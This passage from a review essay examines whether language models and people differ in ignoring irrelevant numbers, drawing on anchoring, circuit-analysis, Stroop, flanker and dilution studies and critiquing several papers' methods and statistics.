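Experiments on anchoring come closer to the question about numbers, because the irrelevant content is itself a number. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured how an anchor contributes to the output without looking inside the model. For six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, he calculated the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 as an answer. One question, for example, was what share of the countries in the United Nations are Asian, after a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65.

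Higher anchors usually led to higher estimates. The typical model's estimate was about 7 points higher with an anchor of 65 than with an anchor of 10, an anchoring index of 0.13.

To measure the anchor's contribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor. He calculated how much adding the anchor changed each answer's log probability for each of the eight combinations of the other three parts. The average of these eight changes is called a Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power. He then averaged the Banzhaf values over all 101 answers and compared the results for the high and low anchors.

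The two measures often disagreed. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimate but had a smaller average contribution than low ones. The number still caused the shift, since nothing else in the prompts differed. But if an anchor doubles the probability of "65%" and halves that of "10%", the estimate rises while the two changes cancel out in the average of the logarithms. The average contribution mainly reflects whether an anchor makes percentages in general more likely, so it is a poor guide to how much the anchor shifts the estimate.

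### Circuits that carry an anchor

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu and Feldman with Sarah Wiegreffe, looked for the pathways inside a model through which an anchor affects the answer. The researchers turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine mentioned one of the anchors. In the control version, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the number, so any difference came from the number, not the length of the text.

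The anchors shifted the average answer in the expected direction in all four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-trained versions). In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49 days. At the average rate for high anchors, an anchor of 49 days would raise the estimate by about 4.6 days in the base Qwen model and 1.4 days in the base Llama model.

The effect depended on the number of options. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, both anchors moved the estimate as expected on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options. With two options, high anchors lowered the average estimate.

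The researchers then treated each model as a network of connected attention heads and MLPs. They ranked the connections by how much each seemed to affect the gap between the logits of the correct option and the anchor's option. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the gap is to small changes in the activations.

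A circuit is a group of top-ranked connections. To test one, the researchers kept the circuit's activations from the control prompt and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. Suppose the correct option leads by 4 in the control prompt and by 2 in the anchored prompt. If the lead is 3.5 when only the circuit keeps its control values, the circuit has recovered three quarters of the difference, and this fraction is its faithfulness.

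Circuits with 5% of the connections had a faithfulness between 0.86 and 1.07 for high anchors, where values above 1 mean that the circuit overshot. For low anchors, faithfulness ranged from 0.41 in the instruction-trained Llama model to 0.92 in the base Qwen model. Random circuits of the same size recovered nothing.

These circuits are large in absolute terms, although the paper calls them sparse. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head has three inputs that can receive the output of any earlier component. That gives roughly 1.6 million connections, so 5% is about 80,000. The paper's overall faithfulness scores of 0.92 to 0.97 for its best method are averages over circuits of every size up to the whole model. A method would still score above 0.95 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behavior with less than 5% of the connections and all of it with 5% or more.

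Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were less faithful than circuits made of connections, so anchoring in these models seems to depend on many pathways rather than a few faulty components. The most important connections were in the middle and late layers in Qwen but earlier in Llama. Only the Llama result resembles the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that anchoring appears in early layers.

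The circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a circuit found with one type of anchor usually worked for the other. A shared circuit could carry information about the anchor's size, as the blending view requires, or it could copy the anchor by matching the number in the slot-machine sentence to the same number among the options. Leaving the anchor out of the options would help to separate these explanations. The model could then no longer choose the anchor itself, but blending should still pull its answer towards the options closest to the anchor.

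*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) also found no single component responsible for the anchoring, in a task where vision-language models judge the slant of a surface from its texture. The researchers disabled each of the 576 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately, then each of the 784 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and no single removal eliminated the anchoring. They did not disable groups of heads, so the test would miss any heads that do the same job as one another.

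### Suppressing heads in a price negotiation

Takenami (武並), Huang and colleagues (2026) did disable a group in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減*, a study published in Japanese without peer review. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct negotiated a price. The seller's opening price served as the anchor, and the buyer's prompt gave a target price. The researchers suspected that the buyer paid too much attention to the anchor and too little to its own target.

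The researchers looked for attention heads that shifted their attention from the anchor to the target when the prompt warned the buyer that the seller was using an anchoring tactic. Of the 2,560 heads, they chose the ten with the largest shift and reduced those heads' outputs in the buyer to a hundredth of their normal size.

The buyer's score is 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays the highest price it is supposed to accept, and negative if it pays more. The table gives averages over 130 test scenarios.

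| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller uses an anchor | Seller uses an anchor, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten chosen heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

For a buyer with a target of $80 and a limit of $100, suppressing the chosen heads would lower the average price under anchoring from $111 to about $108.

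Takenami and colleagues conclude that these heads cause anchoring, but the evidence does not fully support this. The buyer also did slightly better against an ordinary seller, so the gap between its results against ordinary and anchoring sellers, which measures the effect of the tactic, shrank only from 0.46 to 0.39. The paper reports no significance test. If its reported spreads of about 0.6 are standard deviations and the two sets of negotiations are independent, the improvement of 0.13 has a margin of error of about 0.14. Comparing matched scenarios might give a more precise estimate.

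The intervention also weakened everything else these heads do, so it doesn't show that the buyer improved because its target price received more attention. Masking only the anchor in the same ten heads would test this more directly, because the softmax would redistribute the anchor's weight across the target and the rest of the conversation. Warning the buyer in the prompt, without altering any heads, raised its score by 0.21.

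## Whether people select relevant numbers better

The hypothesis includes a claim about people, that they pick out the numbers that matter and disregard the rest. To do this, a person has to work out which information is relevant and then keep everything else from affecting the answer. Psychologists treat the second ability as part of executive control, the capacity to keep to a goal despite habits or distractions. In most laboratory tests of executive control, researchers tell people what to ignore, so the tests don't measure the first ability, which people also need when a prompt is full of unlabelled numbers.

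### Naming colours instead of reading words

In the Stroop task, developed in the 1930s, people name the colour of a word's ink. If the word "red" appears in blue, the right answer is blue, but most people take longer to answer because they read the word automatically. In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed models images of such words and concluded that models lack a form of control that people have.

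PNAS Nexus' press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o correctly named 91% of mismatched colours in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than GPT-4o on the longer lists. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that Claude scored 76% with 20 words, while GPT-4o scored 22%, and that Claude's accuracy fell to 24% with 40 words.

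In an interview in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), Patel says that the models were almost perfect when strings of Xs replaced the words. Trouble identifying colours or keeping track of the list therefore can't explain these results. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. Guessing would have produced some correct answers, so the models were evidently reading the words instead of naming the colours.

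The evidence about people is weaker. TechRadar reports that people stay about 95% accurate even in tests lasting up to an hour. But the press release and the abstract (reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*) don't mention any human participants. The 95% figure probably comes from earlier research, in which people may have seen different lists or one word at a time.

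Patel and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, on a smaller sample, and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 made no mistakes when it wrote and ran code. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision. That is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well attention alone can hold back a habit, but the method won't matter to someone who just wants a correct answer. Patel also says the researchers don't claim that models can't do the task, and that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists.

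The Stroop task contains no numbers, and Patel notes that few other tasks have such a strong habit competing with the instruction. The urge to use a phone number in a question about pens is far weaker than the urge to read a word. A number in a school word problem may come closer to the Stroop distractor, if models have learned from thousands of such problems to use every number.

One detail of the study does bear on irrelevant numbers. Given no instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised an image of ten words in mismatched colours as a Stroop test and began to list each word with its colour, but got only seven right. This was a single conversation, but it resembles the earlier finding that a vision-language model could identify the relevant image while the other images still affected its answer.

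### Good memory, poor control

People might also be bad at ignoring distractors because they cannot hold enough information in mind. De Langis, Park and colleagues found in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026) that models do not have this difficulty. They gave six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families standard psychological tests, using 30 versions of the prompts. The table compares the models' accuracy with approximate human figures from other studies.

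| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Say whether a symbol matches the one three turns ago | 67–85% | 75% |
| Respond to the middle letter, with conflicting letters around it | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Sort cards by a changing, unstated rule | 12–32% | 77% |

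The tests in the first rows favor the models, because a person hears the digits once and typically remembers about seven, whereas a model only has to copy them from its context. Still, the models' advantage in memory did not carry over to the last two tests.

The middle-letter test is called the flanker task. A person might press one button if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. "X X C X X" is easy because every letter goes with the same button, but in "B B C B B" the outer letters go with the wrong one. The models' 40–60% accuracy on conflicting strings like the second is about what they would get by guessing between two responses.

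The models' errors may come from trouble finding the middle letter rather than from failing to ignore the outer ones. A person sees the middle letter at a glance, but a model has to work out which letter it is. In the easy strings, every letter calls for the same response, so a model can answer correctly without finding the middle one. The models' written reasoning included questions about whether "the middle letter" meant the exact centre or the third in the sequence. Asking them to name the middle letter in a string of different letters would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding it.

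Reasoning nearly closed the gap between models and people on this test. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason scored 91.0% on conflicting strings, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary version. Reasoning also raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 63.8% to 98.5%, slightly above the human figures. The models often wrote hundreds of words to make a decision that takes people less than half a second.

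Reasoning helped much less with card sorting, which tests the ability to work out what is relevant. The cards differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols, and the player learns only whether each choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards, the relevant feature changes without warning. With the instructions written for people, none of the six models beat the one-third accuracy expected from choosing a feature at random. Advice on strategy raised some scores, with Qwen2-72B reaching the highest at 52%. The best reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, scored 53% with the same kind of advice. Human players scored 77% without it.

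*Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study with results more favourable to models, tested 108 vision-language models on the Stroop task and on two flanker tasks, one with letters and one with numbers. In the number version, the model sees a row of digits and picks the middle one from two options. Accuracy was clearly lower when the surrounding digits conflicted with the middle one, but it ranged from chance level to nearly perfect across models.

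GPT-4o, like some other models, coped with the standard tasks, but it had trouble with harder versions in which the answer options were also misleading. In one, it had to choose the word whose meaning matched the target's ink colour while ignoring the colours of the options. Luo and colleagues find that the models' errors resemble those of people with little time to respond, although the human data again come from another study. On this account, people and models differ in how much conflict they can handle, and a model that copes with one row of digits may still fail on a list of 40 words.

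### Arbitrary numbers and human estimates

People's estimates are much less selective than their flanker scores suggest. In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% after the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% after it had stopped at 65. The anchoring index for these medians is

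$$\frac{45-25}{65-10} \approx 0.36$$

Valencia-Clavijo's small models had a typical index of only 0.13 on a similar question with the same two anchors. In Jhang's experiment, random numbers hardly moved the strongest models' estimates. By this measure, irrelevant numbers influence people more than they influence these models. However, those models probably knew many of the answers already, while few people in 1974 would have known how many members of the United Nations were African. A fair comparison would use questions that people and models are equally unsure about.

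Wilson, Houston and colleagues, in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), found that arbitrary ID numbers given to participants influenced their estimates of how many physicians were in the phone book. Such effects did not occur when people knew the subject well. Owusu and Feldman similarly found that anchors shift confident models less, but this was true even when the models were wrong.

Replications have mostly confirmed the effect for anchors that look informative. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with over 6,000 people in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found large effects. Their anchors were true statements that a sensible person would use, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. Brewer and Chapman called this kind of anchoring fragile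 in 2002, and Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) found no convincing evidence that numbers in product names affect price estimates. People may therefore resemble recent models more than the wheel experiment suggests, responding strongly to numbers that look like evidence and only weakly to others.

Arithmetic is a stricter test because the problem contains everything needed to answer it. In *Biased calculations*, Smith and Windschitl (2011) asked students whether the answer to a sum such as 728 + 136 + 545 was more or less than a "randomly generated number", and then asked for the answer. That number, the anchor, was either low (between 700 and 900) or high (between 2,100 and 2,300), while the correct answers were between 1,100 and 1,900. The students saw each sum for either 4 or 15 seconds.

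The students' answers were higher after high anchors than after low ones under both time limits. A student might have taken the number as a hint despite its description, so the researchers ran a second experiment with anchors that could hardly be hints. The correct answers were between 4,000 and 8,000, while the anchors were below 1,000 or above 11,000. The students correctly said whether the correct answer was above or below the anchor 95% of the time, yet their own answers still shifted toward the anchors. This counts as integration in the sense used earlier, and neither relevance nor a gap in knowledge easily explains it.

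But the time limits made exact calculation almost impossible. Only 11% of answers in the first experiment were exactly right with 15 seconds, and 2% in the second. The anchors also had more effect when time was shorter, although the difference in the first experiment was not quite statistically significant. Somebody with a pencil and enough time would presumably add up the three numbers and ignore the anchor. The experiments therefore show that people mix an irrelevant number into their estimates when they have to approximate, which is a poor comparison for a model that can write out every step.

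Smith and Windschitl attribute the effect to priming, in which seeing a number makes it easier to think of similar numbers or of the general idea of "large" or "small". Priming a general idea of size is the human counterpart of a shared representation of size in a language model. They cite an experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues in which people who had drawn a long line gave higher estimates of the length of the Mississippi, even though the task gave them no number to copy.

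People seem to use more than one anchor when several are present. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* (2025), people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave estimates between those of people who saw only one of them. The first anchor had more influence, whether or not the anchors were plausible, but the difference was not significant when a distracting task followed each anchor. As with the example answers discussed earlier, some people may have followed one anchor and some the other, rather than blending the two.

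### Irrelevant facts that weaken a judgement

*The Dilution Effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) found that people make less extreme predictions about somebody when they learn irrelevant facts alongside a telling one. Psychologists call this the "dilution effect", and it has nothing to do with softmax. In one experiment, social-work students judged how likely clients were to be child abusers, and irrelevant background details weakened the effect of incriminating information.

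Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that the odds of something are 1 to 4, and a fact emerges that is four times as common when it is true. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second fact that is equally common either way multiplies the odds by 1, so the answer should remain 50%. But if somebody averages the strength of the two facts (on a logarithmic scale) instead of combining them, the multiplier falls from 4 to

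$$\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$$

and the odds are only 1 to 2, or 33%. Two irrelevant facts would lower the answer to about 28%.

Averaging of this kind gives each fact a share of a fixed total, as attention weights do. The hypothesis is that models dilute relevant information while people select it, but people's judgements in this experiment followed the pattern that simple dilution predicts for models. This similarity in answers does not show that brains and transformers share a mechanism. The irrelevant facts were mostly descriptions of people, so the result concerns irrelevant information in general rather than numbers in particular.

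People may also select the wrong number. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) found that answers to standard probability problems cluster around a few values, and that irrelevant changes in wording can alter which value people choose. They explain that people's attention goes to the most striking feature of a problem, so people use the statistics that go with it and neglect others that may matter more.

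A well-known problem about taxis illustrates how this could happen. In a city where 15% of taxis are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi involved in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} \approx 0.41$$

People who consider only the witness answer 80%, and those who consider only the taxis answer 15%. Both groups are highly selective, but they are wrong because each leaves out a relevant number. Models sometimes give answers that look the same, such as the single figures they repeated in Jhang's probability problems.

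### The captain's age

Children sometimes use irrelevant numbers to solve word problems. In 1980, researchers at the French institute IREM told first- and second-graders that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, 78% of the children calculated an answer from the two numbers, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

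According to the review, pupils may know that the answer is absurd. They have learned that school mathematics problems have numerical answers and include numbers for a reason, so they do what they think the teacher expects. This is close to the view that models use a number because its presence suggests that it matters. It also means that the 78% does not measure how well children can tell relevant numbers from irrelevant ones, particularly as the problem contains no relevant numbers.

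The review also tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, five times on each of 287 word problems. Twenty-seven of these were nonsensical, with missing information or an impossible situation. The models declined to answer these about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain's age, which is famous and may have been in their training data. They often calculated an answer to subtler ones. In one response, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, noted that this was unusual, and carried on. Even o3, a reasoning model, gave an ordinary numerical solution to nonsensical problems 29% of the time.

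The reviewers suspect that models still do better than pupils on such problems while making the same kind of error, but they did not test any pupils. They did compare o3 with students on 20 ordinary problems from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. Students solved 41% of these on average, while o3 solved all of them every time. It also solved all 20 new problems that the reviewers wrote with the same mathematics in a different setting, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score. But the PISA comparison does not vary the irrelevant numbers, so it can't show whether they reduce students' accuracy more than o3's.

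### Testing people and models together

*Bias by Necessity* (May 2026) appears to compare models and people more directly. Wu, Guo and Yiu measured anchoring in 12 models and ran two experiments on people. They argue that processing information in sequence produces similar biases in both, and they claim to prove that anchoring is unavoidable in models.

The proof begins with the fact that a later token gives an earlier anchor some attention weight, so the anchor contributes to the vectors from which the model computes its answer. Wu and colleagues express its influence as mutual information, which is how much the answer reveals about the anchor. For a model with 32 layers, an average attention weight of 0.05 on the anchor and 2 nats of information in the anchor's value vector (a nat is a unit of information), they put the minimum at

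$$32 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

This minimum cannot be right for Wu and colleagues' own experiment, which used a low and a high anchor for each question. An answer can carry at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information about which of the two appeared. They call their figure a rough estimate, but a minimum cannot be larger than the maximum. The error comes from assuming that whatever enters a vector must reach the answer, when later layers may cancel it or leave it unused. Even a valid minimum above zero would not show anchoring in the usual sense, because the influence could be tiny or push answers away from the anchor.

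They also claim that earlier tokens necessarily receive more total attention than later ones. Their proof leaves out a term and works only if positions that can see both tokens give them equal attention on average. A head that attends mainly to recent tokens wouldn't meet that condition.

The first human experiment tested whether an anchor has more effect when it comes before background information than after it. The 289 participants answered eight questions, such as the length of the Nile. The measure was the distance between the estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor. If the true value is 30, the anchor 70 and the estimate 50, the result is 20/40, or 0.5. A lower value means stronger anchoring, the reverse of the anchoring index used above. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second, so the earlier anchor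 had more influence.

Wu and colleagues report this as a standardised difference of 0.52, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 they had predicted from their theory. But the difference works out to about 0.79 from their own means and standard deviations, and about 0.76 from their test statistic, both well above the predicted range.

The prediction is also less impressive than it looks. It multiplies an asymmetry derived from the models by a constant, $\kappa$:

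$$d = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-0.0127 \times 4}) \approx 0.05\,\kappa$$

The predicted value falls between 0.35 and 0.55 only if $\kappa$ is between about 7 and 11. Wu and colleagues set $\kappa$ using earlier anchoring research on people, so the size of the predicted effect comes mostly from human data rather than from the models.

The results also cannot show whether people or models are more easily anchored. The models answered 20 questions, with the anchor at one of eight positions in a passage, and the six models listed had anchoring rates of 38% to 51%. The people answered eight questions and were scored on a different scale. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also several generations old. The preregistrations are available only on request, which makes it harder to check what the researchers had planned.

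A proper comparison would give people and models the same questions and anchors, include a version without an anchor, and calculate the same index for both. Word problems would suit this better than estimates. GSM-IC and Qu and Gomes's problems come with and without a distractor, so an experimenter could count how many correct answers each group loses when the distractor is added and how many of its wrong answers contain the irrelevant number.

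### Capacity, motivation and instructions

If such an experiment found a gap between people and models, the cause might not be that one selects relevant numbers better. People have limited time and memory, and both affect anchoring. Besides the effect of time pressure on sums, Wu and colleagues' second experiment found that the position of an anchor mattered more when people had to remember six digits instead of two. The digits were also irrelevant numbers, so they could have influenced the estimates. Position also mattered more for people with lower working-memory capacity, with a standardised effect of 0.61 in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest. For a model, the closest equivalent of extra time is room to reason before answering. This helped greatly on the flanker task, but Claude Opus 4 used irrelevant numbers more often when it reasoned for longer about very easy questions.

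Low motivation does not appear to explain much of the effect of irrelevant numbers on people, even when they are bored students or paid volunteers answering trivia questions. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger found that people who expected to justify their judgements were more swayed by irrelevant facts, perhaps because they tried harder to use everything they had been told. It is unclear what would count as motivation in a model, since a request to try hard is also an instruction.

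Instructions probably affect the fairness of a comparison most. In the Stroop and flanker tasks, experimenters tell people exactly what to ignore, while the solver of a word problem has to find the distractor. A person's success on the first kind of task therefore can't be fairly compared with a model's failure on the second. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) later found that effort helped only when people knew they could leave something out. Accountable people stopped diluting their judgements when the experimenters made clear that the information might not all be relevant, while people who were not accountable continued to do so.

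Even clear instructions do not always stop irrelevant numbers from influencing people. Smith and Windschitl told students that their anchors were random, and Wilson and colleagues found that people had difficulty resisting anchors even after a warning. Judging by Jhang's results, the strongest recent models respond better to such labels. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could give people and models the same problems with and without a sentence saying that some numbers may be irrelevant, and with either a few seconds or plenty of time. For models, the time conditions would be an immediate answer or written reasoning. If people still did better when both groups had the sentence and enough time, the more likely explanation would be that people select relevant numbers better.
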